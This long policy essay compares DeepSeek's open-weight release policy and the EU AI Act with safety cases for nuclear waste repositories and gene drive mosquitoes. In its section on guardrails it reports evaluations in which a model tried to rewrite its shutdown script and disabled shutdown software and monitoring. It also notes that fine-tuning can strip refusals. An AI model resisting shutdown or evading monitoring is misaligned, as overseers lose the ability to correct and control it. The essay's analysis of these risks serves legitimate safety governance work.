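DeepSeek plans to record five things for each possible harm: severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution, and cumulative contribution. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists these without defining them. The marginal contribution is presumably the risk a release adds to existing risk, and the cumulative contribution is the combined risk from that release and earlier ones. A cumulative record would show how small increases add up across releases, which Thinking Machines' comparison of Inkling with existing models did not. It would restrain DeepSeek only if the company also set a limit on the total, and none of the press accounts mentions one.

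At L2, DeepSeek must also prioritise safeguards that still work after release. It lists three layers of safeguards. In training, it screens and filters the pretraining data, then trains the model to behave safely. On its servers, it runs guardrails. For open weights, it publishes a model card and sometimes a technical report, and relies on licence terms that cover the harms the policy identifies.

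Neither the guardrails nor the refusal training will last after release. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows any use, so a ban on harmful uses would have to appear in separate terms. Such terms would restrain law-abiding companies but not attackers. Filtering the training data probably lasts longest, though attacks that needed few resources have undone it in several experiments. Other Chinese companies seem to be moving towards limiting what their models can do. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models.

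DeepSeek makes its release decision after training, when it is too late to filter the training data. If it then finds the residual risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Pausing is the most dependable of these options because attackers can easily undo "unlearning".

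### What changes when testers switch off the guardrails

DeepSeek says it will test every open-weight candidate without its server-side guardrails. Shortly before the policy came out, an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned from Concordia AI found that one of its models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, behaved worse without guardrails. 程 reports that the results were published on 25 November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down, at a rate of 40 per cent without guardrails and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

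A test of the hosted service alone would therefore have understated the rate for downloaded copies by more than a factor of three. If runs are independent, someone who gave the downloaded model five such tasks would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt, compared with 47 per cent on the hosted service. These rates come from a test scenario and are not estimates for everyday use. But the result matters for honest users, because nobody had retrained the model to misbehave. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) described a similar result from a Chinese safety group, which found that DeepSeek's latest model was safer than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

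Refusal training stays in the weights when the guardrails are switched off, and it can hide the model's capabilities, as it did with gpt-oss-120b. Switching off the guardrails is therefore not enough for a worst-case test. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe tests with the filters off but do not mention malicious fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, a model that belongs in L2 or L3 for biology could be placed in L1 because it refuses the questions.

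The comparison can also put DeepSeek's own model in too high a tier. DeepSeek can reach rival closed models only through their providers' services, where guardrails may block dangerous questions and make the rivals look weaker than they are. Harmless stand-in tasks would reduce errors in both directions, since models have less reason to refuse them.

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek also distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to. This distinction is valid for a hosted model or unaltered copies of an open one, but not for copies that an attacker has fine-tuned.

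### Which open-weight models the EU rules cover

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Developers of open-source models need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The MIT licence meets this condition, but a licence that forbids commercial use does not. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

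An open-weight model loses both exemptions if it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer. The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

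The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. If the chips ran at about 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is typical, training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. OpenAI still thought the model warranted a worst-case study.

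People who modify a model will rarely have duties under these rules. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model right at the systemic-risk threshold, that is about as much as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. METR's biology start-up and a hobbyist who strips out refusals would probably both use far less. Almost all of the burden therefore falls on the original developer, who has to anticipate such changes before release.

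### The safety margin in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter singles out the same four areas as DeepSeek's policy, except that it groups radiological and nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones. DeepSeek also promises to protect its models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, the same three dangers the Code lists. DeepSeek probably had the Code in mind when it wrote its policy.

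Signatories must decide in advance what risk they will accept. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain how the tiers show whether the risk is acceptable. They must then leave a safety margin for three sources of error:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance through better tools;
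- the tests may have missed some of its abilities;
- the safeguards may fail, or someone may remove them.

A developer that cannot show the risk is acceptable must withhold or restrict the model, or reduce the risk and assess it again.

Published weights need a wider margin, as an invented example shows. Suppose the unacceptable tier begins at 60 points and the model scores 45 with its safeguards removed, leaving a margin of 15. The developer allows 5 points for abilities the tests missed and 4 points a year for better tools. A hosted model that the developer will reassess after a year needs a margin of 9 points, so 15 is ample. For published weights, the allowances add up to 15 points after two and a half years. The allowance for missed abilities may also be much too small, as Japan's AI Safety Institute learned from its first run of GLM-5.3.

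By the time of release, the developer must send a model report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to justify the decision to proceed, describe the margin and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions could work much like the expiry date that an inability claim needs because it becomes less reliable with age. For example, the developer might state that its case depends on no publicly available AI agent being able to run a certain kind of laboratory work.

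The Code also has a shorter route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Developers who use it can skip some outside testing. The reference model must have gone through the full process, or have been on the market before the Code came out, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not differ in any way that would foreseeably increase the risk.

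The Code's comparison is stricter than DeepSeek's L1 tier, which compares a candidate with the strongest open-weight model, whether or not anyone has judged that model acceptable. The Code also makes it hard to use a closed model as the reference for an open one, because losing the guardrails is itself a relevant difference. But the test for "no higher" relies on benchmarks, so a more dangerous model could still pass if the benchmarks don't measure what makes it dangerous.

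Few of the leading developers of open-weight models were on the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

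### Which duties a developer can still meet

A developer can still carry out some of the Code's duties after publishing a model's weights. It can search forums, software repositories and new research for signs of misuse, and give users a way to report problems. When better testing methods appear, it can retest the published weights and send the AI Office an updated report. It can also report serious incidents, for which the Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. DeepSeek promises to monitor press reports and research in a similar way, and to provide a contact channel.

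Other duties end or can no longer be fully carried out once the weights are public. The developer no longer has to keep the weights secure, and it can monitor and filter use only on its own servers. The Code lists widening access in stages as a possible safeguard, but this works only until the weights are released.

The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order could stop the developer from distributing the weights, but it would not remove copies already downloaded. The threat of a fine therefore has most of its effect before release, when the developer can still delay.

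### Who checks the margin

| | DeepSeek's policy | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Relative tiers, then absolute red lines without fixed numbers | Measurable tiers that the developer defines, with a relative route for similarly safe models |
| Who checks the margin | An internal ethics committee | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office receives the report |
| What the public sees | Test summaries and reasons for release in the model card | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
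| If the margin proves wrong | Monitoring, and changes to later training | Updated report, incident reports, possible orders and fines |

DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal and product. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. The separation is useful, but everyone involved still works for a company that benefits from a popular release. 刘 questions whether developers will keep to rules they set themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek could also change the policy between one model and the next.

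The European arrangement is stronger than DeepSeek's policy because the AI Office has no stake in a release and can demand information and test a model itself. But the AI Office does not approve models in advance, so a developer can submit a report and publish the weights the same day. If officials later find the safety margin too small, the weights will already be public. For open-weight models, a waiting period between the report and the release would be more useful than a larger fine.

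Neither DeepSeek's policy nor the EU Code of Practice specifies how wide the margin must be. DeepSeek has to record it internally, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. Outsiders may therefore learn that a margin exists but not how large it is, as happened when OpenAI kept its threshold for biology private. DeepSeek could publish the red line, the estimated risk and the allowance for error without revealing dangerous test questions. Hospitals and software maintainers would then have some idea of how long they had to prepare.

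Guancha (观察者网) reports that if safety results fall short, DeepSeek will trace the cause and adjust its training data, training methods or detection. When a safety margin proves wrong, these remedies mostly help the next model.

### Acting on hosts and computing providers

Governments can still pressure the companies that store and run a published model. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a website that hosts other people's files can be liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and does not act quickly. If a court or regulator found that distributing a particular set of weights was illegal, large model libraries would have a strong reason to delete them. That finding would be hard to make about a general model with many lawful users, and even then copies could remain on file-sharing networks and on servers outside the EU.

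Computing providers may have more influence, because the largest models need expensive chips that most people rent. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models with potentially dangerous abilities. These checks could make it riskier for an attacker to rent the sixteen H200 chips that Inkling needs at full precision.

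Identity checks by cloud providers would do much less against fine-tuning, because an attack that needs little compute would look like any other small job. Attackers have also installed an open-weight model in a cloud system they had taken over, and there the provider would have checked the victim's identity instead of theirs. A provider could look for misuse by inspecting what its customers run, but many organisations choose open weights so that nobody else sees their data. As models shrink and chips get cheaper, more attackers will be able to run a capable model on their own machines.

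## Nuclear waste repositories: arguing for safety after the operator has left

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than any company or government can promise to guard it. Several countries plan to bury it deep in rock, seal the tunnels and leave. First, the organisation responsible has to show that the repository will stay safe without anyone monitoring or repairing it. A developer who publishes a model's weights has to make a similar argument, but waste engineers have worked on theirs for decades. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that Finland granted the repository's operating licence on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began.

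### What a post-closure safety case has to show

A post-closure safety case is an argument that a repository will remain safe after it is sealed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets the international requirements in *Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2011). The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a group of mostly rich countries with nuclear industries, describes good practice in *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013).

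The main requirement is passive safety, which means the rock and the engineered barriers must contain the waste without maintenance or surveillance. The IAEA reasons that people may stop carrying out any measure that depends on them, and that this becomes more likely the longer the measure is needed. If a country had a 1 per cent chance each year of abandoning a site, for example, the chance that it would still be guarding the site after *n* years would be 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent after one century and 5 per cent after three.

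Future governments may still fence the site, restrict drilling and keep records. For a deep repository, the IAEA's 2012 guide to safety cases for waste disposal treats such measures as extra protection, not as a reason to build weaker barriers. The NEA says a safety case must not assume that records or warning markers will prevent intrusion for more than a few centuries.

A repository also needs several barriers that work through different physical and chemical processes, so that a single cause is unlikely to make them all fail. Different barriers can take over as the site ages. In a Belgian design that the IAEA guide describes, the engineered barriers contain all the waste for the first few thousand years, while it is hot, and a thick layer of clay then slows whatever escapes.

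To test the barriers, analysts list the features, events and processes that could affect the site, such as earthquakes, corrosion and ice ages. They discard those that are too unlikely or too weak to matter, record why, and combine the rest into scenarios. A base scenario describes what they expect to happen, and others describe less likely possibilities. Analysts also run "what if" scenarios, in which they assume a barrier fails, to see how much protection the other barriers give.

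For each scenario, they estimate the radiation dose to people living nearby. The IAEA's design limit for natural processes is 0.3 millisieverts a year, or an annual risk of fatal cancer or serious hereditary harm of about one in 100,000. An average person receives about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. The total risk in year *t* is

*R*(*t*) = γ · Σ *p*ᵢ · *D*ᵢ(*t*)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of scenario *i*, *D*ᵢ(*t*) is the dose it causes in that year, and γ is the chance of harm per unit of dose.

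This sum can hide a bad outcome. Suppose an event would give the neighbours 30 millisieverts a year for 1,000 years, but analysts know only that it will happen sometime in the next 100,000 years. The expected dose in any given year is 0.3 millisieverts, which just meets the limit, yet the people alive at the time would receive a hundred times as much. The IAEA guide calls this "risk dilution" and notes that decision makers may learn more from seeing the dose and its probability separately.

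Nobody can run an experiment for 100,000 years, so the NEA recommends several lines of evidence that can make up for one another's gaps. One is the natural analogue, a place where similar materials have lasted a very long time. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium ore sustained natural nuclear reactions about two billion years ago, and the plutonium they produced hardly moved before it decayed. At Cigar Lake in Canada, clay has surrounded a rich uranium deposit more than 400 metres down for over a billion years. These cases show that containment over such periods is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it is likely, because deposits that dissolved long ago leave little for geologists to find.

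### The Swedish design

Sweden's KBS-3 design, which Finland also uses, is the most developed plan for spent fuel. SKB, a company owned by the Swedish nuclear industry, intends to bury about 6,000 canisters nearly 500 metres down at Forsmark on the Baltic coast. Each barrier has its own job:

- **Canister.** A copper shell five centimetres thick resists corrosion. A cast-iron insert supports it against the pressure of water, clay and, in a future ice age, an ice sheet.
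- **Bentonite clay.** The clay swells when wet and fills the gaps around the canister. Water barely flows through it, so dissolved substances can move only by diffusion, which is very slow. It also cushions the canister if the rock shifts.
- **Bedrock.** The rock keeps the waste away from people and the surface climate. At that depth, Forsmark has few fractures that carry water.

The fuel also helps, because it is a ceramic that dissolves so slowly that a breached canister would take millions of years to release most of its contents.

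SKB made its case for the site in *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011), usually known as SR-Site. It covers a million years and several ice ages. Two kinds of failure account for most of the calculated risk. In one, fresh meltwater from an ice sheet washes away some of the clay, and sulphide in the groundwater then corrodes the copper. In the other, a large earthquake shifts the rock along a fracture and shears a canister.

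Swedish rules limit the annual risk of harm to one in a million for a typical member of the most exposed group, which is ten times stricter than the IAEA's figure. The regulator assumes a 7.3 per cent chance of harm per sievert, so the limit corresponds to 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.073, or about 14 millionths of a sievert a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the average dose from natural radiation. In SKB's central calculations, on average fewer than one of the 6,000 canisters fails in a million years, and the risk stays at or below roughly a tenth of the limit.

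### The dispute over copper

This result depends heavily on the copper resisting corrosion. According to standard chemistry, copper hardly reacts with pure, oxygen-free water. The oxygen trapped in the tunnels at closure should run out early, after which only small amounts of sulphide would reach the canisters. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper corroded in oxygen-free water and gave off hydrogen. He and his colleague Peter Szakálos revived the claim in 2007, and it became the main scientific objection to KBS-3.

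SKB paid for new experiments, including some at Uppsala University, which did not show the continuing corrosion Hultquist had reported. It also argued that the clay would let hydrogen escape so slowly that the reaction, even if real, would remove little copper.

The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because the relevant corrosion rates are so small. A five-centimetre copper shell that has to last a million years can lose no more than 50 nanometres a year on average. Over 20 years that is a thousandth of a millimetre, and oxygen trapped at the start of a test can remove more than that. When SKB dug up copper that had spent 20 years in heated clay in its underground laboratory, it attributed the corrosion to early oxygen, but critics who looked at the same copper disagreed.

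The question reached the Land and Environment Court in Nacka, near Stockholm, which had to advise the government on the application. In January 2018 the court advised against approval unless SKB could show that the repository would be safe despite five uncertainties about the canister: corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting, cracking under stress, embrittlement by hydrogen, and the effect of radiation on the last three.

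The nuclear regulator, SSM, recommended approval on the same day. It had hired about 30 outside experts or organisations to help examine the case (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014, *SSM’s Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository*). An international team had also reviewed SR-Site for the Swedish government and judged it credible enough for the decision at hand. According to the team's report, the NEA's *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden*, SKB could correct factual errors in the draft but had no say in the conclusions.

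The court and SSM disagreed mainly about timing. SSM thought later licensing steps could settle the remaining questions about copper, while the court held that environmental law required answers before permission was granted. SKB submitted more evidence in 2019, and SSM again found it sufficient. The municipality of Östhammar, which could have vetoed the project, voted in favour in 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022.

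The court was right that a million-year claim should not rest on an open question about its main barrier. SSM's view was also defensible, because the government was only allowing SKB to build the repository. SKB needs further approval before it can put any fuel underground, so Sweden can still stop if the copper proves worse than expected. A developer who publishes weights while a safety question is still open has no later step at which to answer it.

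### A century between the first canister and closure

Sweden has been building its repository at Forsmark since 2025, according to a note from Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management reposted by nuclear-news (2026). SKB revised its safety case, *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), in December 2025. The government approved the next part of the national research programme in June 2026, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026).

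Finland is further ahead with its repository, Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto. The waste company Posiva applied for an operating licence in December 2021. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the ministry first wanted an opinion from the regulator, STUK, by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. STUK reported in August that the facility met the safety requirements. STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

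Even with a licence, Posiva cannot start burying canisters until it finishes its tests and STUK inspects the facility. Workers began drilling the first hole for a canister in late August, more than 400 metres down in rock 1.9 billion years old, according to World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026). Posiva plans to bury about 3,300 canisters, at most 60 a year, and to continue until the 2120s, when it will seal the site and hand responsibility to the state. It has to give STUK an updated long-term safety case within ten years.

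The IAEA requires this step-by-step approach everywhere. At each decision, the operator presents an updated safety case that includes what it has learned from digging, building and testing. The NEA lists options for when the case is too weak, including postponing the decision, changing the design, choosing another site and even retrieving waste already underground.

Some countries require that the waste remain retrievable. French law, for example, requires a deep repository to be reversible for at least 100 years. However, the IAEA does not allow safety standards to be relaxed on the grounds that somebody could dig the waste up. It also warns against using retrievability as an excuse to put off closure indefinitely, and asks analysts to work out what would happen if nobody ever closed the site.

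Nuclear waste can be hard to remove from a repository when nobody planned to retrieve it. Between 1967 and 1978, operators placed about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste in Asse II, a former salt mine in Germany. Groundwater has been leaking in since 1988. In 2013 the German parliament ordered the waste to be retrieved, but the work is not due to start until the 2030s. It will be slow, expensive and dangerous for the workers, but it is possible because the drums are still where the operators left them.

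### People who drill without knowing what is there

Engineers can't measure what people will do in 5,000 years the way they can measure how fast copper corrodes. The IAEA guide concentrates on inadvertent intrusion, in which someone disturbs the waste after society has forgotten about it. It tells analysts to use "stylised" scenarios, which are simple, agreed stories based on today's technology. They show what an intrusion might do and are not meant as forecasts.

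The IAEA sets the response according to the dose that intrusion would cause to people living around the site. Below 1 millisievert a year, no further effort is needed. Between 1 and 20, the designers should make reasonable efforts to reduce the likelihood of intrusion or its effects. Above 20, they should consider another way of disposing of the waste. For deep repositories, the main protections are depth and a site without oil, ore or other resources worth drilling for.

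The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico lacks that second protection. The US Department of Energy has buried waste from nuclear weapons work there since 1999, about 650 metres down in a bed of salt, in a region full of oil and gas wells. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a safety case that covers 10,000 years and cannot rely on guards, fences or other active controls after the first 100.

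The EPA also makes the department assume that companies will keep drilling deep wells at random, at the same rate as they did in the region over the previous century. If λ is the number of wells per unit of area per year, *A* the area of the waste and *T* the number of years without guards, the expected number of hits is λ*AT*, and the chance of none is e^(−λ*AT*). The department's 1996 application used a rate of 46.8 wells per square kilometre per 10,000 years. The waste rooms cover roughly a tenth of a square kilometre, so the expected number of hits in the remaining 9,900 years is about 4.6, and the chance of none is about 1 per cent.

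WIPP's safety case therefore largely assumes that intrusion will happen and estimates how much waste would come up. The total release over 10,000 years must have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a fixed limit and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that limit.

This approach is easy to check, but it assumes that the last hundred years are a good guide to the next 10,000. They were a poor guide even to the next 25, because new ways of extracting oil from shale brought a boom to the region, and the drilling rate had roughly doubled by the department's 2019 application. The department could correct its figure because the EPA reviews WIPP every five years until it closes. The department also asked for credit for the earth banks and granite markers it plans to leave as warnings, but the EPA refused.

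The operator's presence also mattered at WIPP in 2014, when a drum burst underground because workers at the Los Alamos laboratory had packed it with an unsuitable absorbent. The accident released some radiation and stopped disposal for almost three years. A safety case for the distant future could easily have missed such an ordinary mistake, but the operator was still there to deal with it.

American regulators chose a different method for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned repository for the country's spent fuel. In 1995, a National Academy of Sciences committee had found no scientific basis for estimating the likelihood of future intrusion, so the rules required an analysis of a single stylised borehole. The Department of Energy had to determine the earliest time a waste package would be decayed enough for a driller to go through it without noticing, then calculate the effect on groundwater.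 Sweden's rules also exclude intrusion from the risk total, and SKB reports it separately.

| | Period covered | Main limit | Future drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsmark | Up to 1 million years | Annual risk of one in a million | Stylised scenarios, reported separately |
| WIPP | 10,000 years | Total release, at two levels of probability | Random wells at the rate of the past century |
| Yucca Mountain | 1 million years, since 2008 | 0.15 millisieverts a year for 10,000 years, then 1 | One stylised borehole |

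The probabilistic method gives a total that regulators can compare with a limit, but that total is only as reliable as the drilling rate used to calculate it. The stylised method avoids using a number that nobody can defend, but it doesn't settle how much the scenario should count.

### How long the case has to hold

The EPA's 2001 rules for Yucca Mountain limited doses to 0.15 millisieverts a year for 10,000 years, the same period as at WIPP, rather than the million years the rules later covered. But Congress had told the agency to follow the National Academy's advice, and the Academy's 1995 committee had found that doses might peak tens or hundreds of thousands of years later, after the waste packages had decayed. The committee recommended judging the site at the time of peak risk, within the roughly one million years for which the geology would be stable.

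The state of Nevada and environmental groups sued. In July 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 10,000-year period because it was inconsistent with the Academy's advice. The EPA had argued that calculations beyond 10,000 years were too uncertain to regulate by. In 2008 it extended the period to a million years, but made the limit almost seven times looser after the first 10,000. Critics saw this as unfair to later generations. The EPA said the looser limit reflected the greater uncertainty, though uncertainty could equally have been a reason for a stricter one.

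The court based its decision on the wording of a statute, but the committee's point applies more widely. If a safety case stops before the danger peaks, it can leave out most of the harm even if everything in it is correct.

For both American sites, the EPA requires a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet the limits, because it accepts that absolute proof is impossible over such long periods. Analysts must consider the full range of reasonable values, not only the most extreme ones, and must not leave out an important factor because it is hard to measure. This standard is sensible for a claim that nobody can test directly, but it leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement. It has never been applied in a final licensing decision for Yucca Mountain. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and the project has been stalled since.

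### Doubts about predicting so far ahead

Some scientists doubt that anyone can make such a case. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that nobody can verify a computer model of a natural system such as groundwater. Natural systems are open, so factors outside the model can always affect them. A model can also match past measurements for the wrong reasons, so agreement with the data makes it more credible but does not prove that it will be right about a future unlike the past.

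For example, the designers of the Yucca Mountain repository had relied on water moving very slowly through the dry rock. In 1996, researchers reported traces of chlorine-36 from 1950s nuclear tests at the depth of the planned tunnels, which suggested that some water had travelled that far in less than 50 years. Later studies did not settle whether the finding was correct. The Department of Energy added titanium shields above the waste packages to keep off dripping water, so the safety case came to rely more on engineering and less on the rock.

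Defenders reply that a safety case does not have to predict the future in detail. The IAEA guide says dose estimates for the distant future are not predictions of people's health. It suggests that for deep repositories, models can give meaningful upper limits over tens of thousands of years or more. For later periods, it suggests using simpler estimates and arguments based on the stability of the rock instead.

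This answers part of the objection. If SKB's result were wrong by a factor of five, the risk would still be below the Swedish limit, and the barriers do not all depend on the same model. But a wide margin does not help much against a process nobody has thought of, and Oreskes and her colleagues were right that agreement with past data cannot rule out such a process. The better defence of burial is that the alternatives also carry risk. The waste already exists, and keeping it at the surface relies on people to guard it, repackage it and pay for its storage for longer than any state has lasted.

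### What developers of open weights can borrow

The IAEA's rule against relying on people in the future to keep a repository safe is the easiest part to apply to open-weight models. Monitoring for misuse, licence terms and the deletion of files by hosting sites are useful, but a safety case for published weights should still hold if they lapse. A regulator could let a developer count DNA screening and software patching for a fixed number of years, as the EPA does with fences at WIPP, and ask what happens afterwards. Few capable models would pass such a test today, but it would at least show how long a release depends on other people's work.

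Developers could also write down their scenarios and the possibilities they considered and rejected. The scenarios might include an attacker fine-tuning the model on expert data, a start-up improving the model and republishing it, better tools becoming available in three years, and a government repealing its screening rules. "What if" scenarios would each assume that one safeguard is missing.

Developers of open-weight models would often find the IAEA's demand for separate barriers hard to meet. Refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant training all change the weights, so fine-tuning can undo all three. By the IAEA's standard, they are closer to one barrier than three. Screening by a DNA supplier is more independent, unless the model helps the buyer evade it.

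Repeated review before closure is also useful, provided developers recognize that publishing weights is their equivalent of sealing the tunnels. Finland will have a century between depositing its first canister and sealing the tunnels, while Z.ai had two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing it. A developer that widens access in stages could update its safety case at each stage, though whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the developer expects to learn.

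The 2004 ruling suggests a way to check a safety case's expiry date. A developer should estimate when its model will be most dangerous and make sure the safety case covers that time. For hacking, this may be the first few months after release, before maintainers have fixed the flaws the model can find. For biology, it may be years later, when better tools make up for the model's weaknesses.

### Where the comparison breaks down

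A repository's safety case rests on slow physical processes, such as diffusion through clay, whose rates scientists can measure or bound. Publishing new research doesn't change those rates, but it can sharply reduce the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. Developers also have no equivalent of Oklo, the site in Gabon where much of the waste from natural fission reactors has stayed near where it formed for almost two billion years. Open models capable of serious harm have existed for a year or two at most, which is too short a record to tell us much about the next twenty.

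Radioactive waste becomes less dangerous as it decays. After about 100,000 years, spent fuel is roughly as toxic as the uranium ore it came from, so the barriers matter less as they age. A published model does not decay, and better tools can make it more dangerous.

A developer also has alternatives that a waste engineer lacks. It can keep a model on its own servers for as long as it likes, or erase it, whereas nobody can delete spent fuel. This makes it much harder for the developer to argue that every option other than release is worse.

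The most serious difference is that repository cases generally leave out deliberate intrusion. The IAEA guide says that analysts need not calculate its risks, because people who knowingly dig up waste will probably take precautions, and are responsible for the result if they do not. It adds that the present generation cannot protect future societies from their own actions. The guide acknowledges that third parties might suffer too, but this is a minor case for a repository, because digging through 400 metres of rock takes heavy equipment and a long time, and the diggers would be among the first to receive a dose. With published weights, the intruder downloads a file in private and other people suffer the harm, so deliberate misuse is the main subject of the safety case and cannot be left out.

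Repositories face one deliberate threat that resembles misuse of a model. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which a government could try to recover for weapons. The IAEA requires some inspection arrangements for spent fuel to continue after the repository is sealed, rather than relying on the copper, clay and rock alone. It suggests satellites, aerial photographs and seismic sensors that could detect digging. These measures depend on someone continuing to monitor the site and someone having the power to act if digging starts.

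## Gene drive mosquitoes: assessing a release designed to spread

Gene drive mosquitoes are useful only if they spread, so biologists who want to release them have to defend that spread, whereas a waste company has to show that buried material will stay where it is. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to well over half of an animal's offspring, so a small release can change a whole wild population. The main target is malaria, which the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. As of late 2026, no research group had announced an outdoor release of an engineered gene drive organism.

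### How a homing drive spreads

Mosquitoes, like people, have two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. A gene that sits on only one copy therefore reaches about half of the offspring. A homing drive changes those odds:

1. Researchers insert the drive at a chosen place on one chromosome. It includes the gene for Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA, and the code for a guide molecule that leads Cas9 to the same place on a chromosome without the drive.
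2. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent.
3. The cell repairs the cut by using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive across.
4. Both chromosomes now have the drive, so nearly every egg or sperm has it too.

The copying sometimes fails. Let *c* be the conversion rate, the share of drive-free chromosomes that end up with the drive. Half of a carrier's eggs or sperm would have the drive even without copying, and a share *c* of the other half gain it, so the carrier passes the drive to (1 + *c*)/2 of its offspring. If *c* is 0.9, that is 95 per cent.

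A small advantage in each generation adds up quickly. Let *q* be the drive's share of all copies of the chromosome. If mating is random and the drive does no harm, its share in the next generation is *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*). With *c* at 0.9, a drive that starts at 1 per cent passes 50 per cent in the seventh generation and 99 per cent in the tenth. Ten mosquito generations take about a year.

A drive can also spread while harming its carriers. If carriers leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring, a rare drive's share multiplies by about (1 + *c*)(1 − *s*) in each generation. At a conversion rate *c* of 0.9, the drive keeps spreading unless carriers leave at least about 47 per cent fewer offspring. Natural selection would quickly remove an ordinary gene that reduced offspring by nearly that much.

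Resistance to the drive is the main obstacle. A cell sometimes repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which can change a few letters of the DNA. The guide molecule then no longer matches the site, so the mosquito's descendants inherit a chromosome that the drive can't cut. If that chromosome still works normally, selection favours it over the drive.

### What the drive does, and how long it lasts

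A suppression drive reduces the number of mosquitoes, for instance by making females sterile. A modification drive leaves the mosquitoes alive but gives them a new trait, such as resistance to the malaria parasite. In 2015 Gantz and colleagues built a modification drive in *Anopheles stephensi*, an Asian malaria mosquito, and it reached about 99.5 per cent of the offspring, according to *Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment*. The Ifakara Health Institute in Tanzania is working on the same approach in its Transmission Zero project, as allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports.

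A self-sustaining gene drive keeps spreading after releases stop, while a self-limiting one fades. *A male-drive female-sterile system* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-limiting design for *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes. A single copy makes a female sterile, but males stay fertile and pass the drive to most of their offspring. Repeated releases eliminated caged populations.

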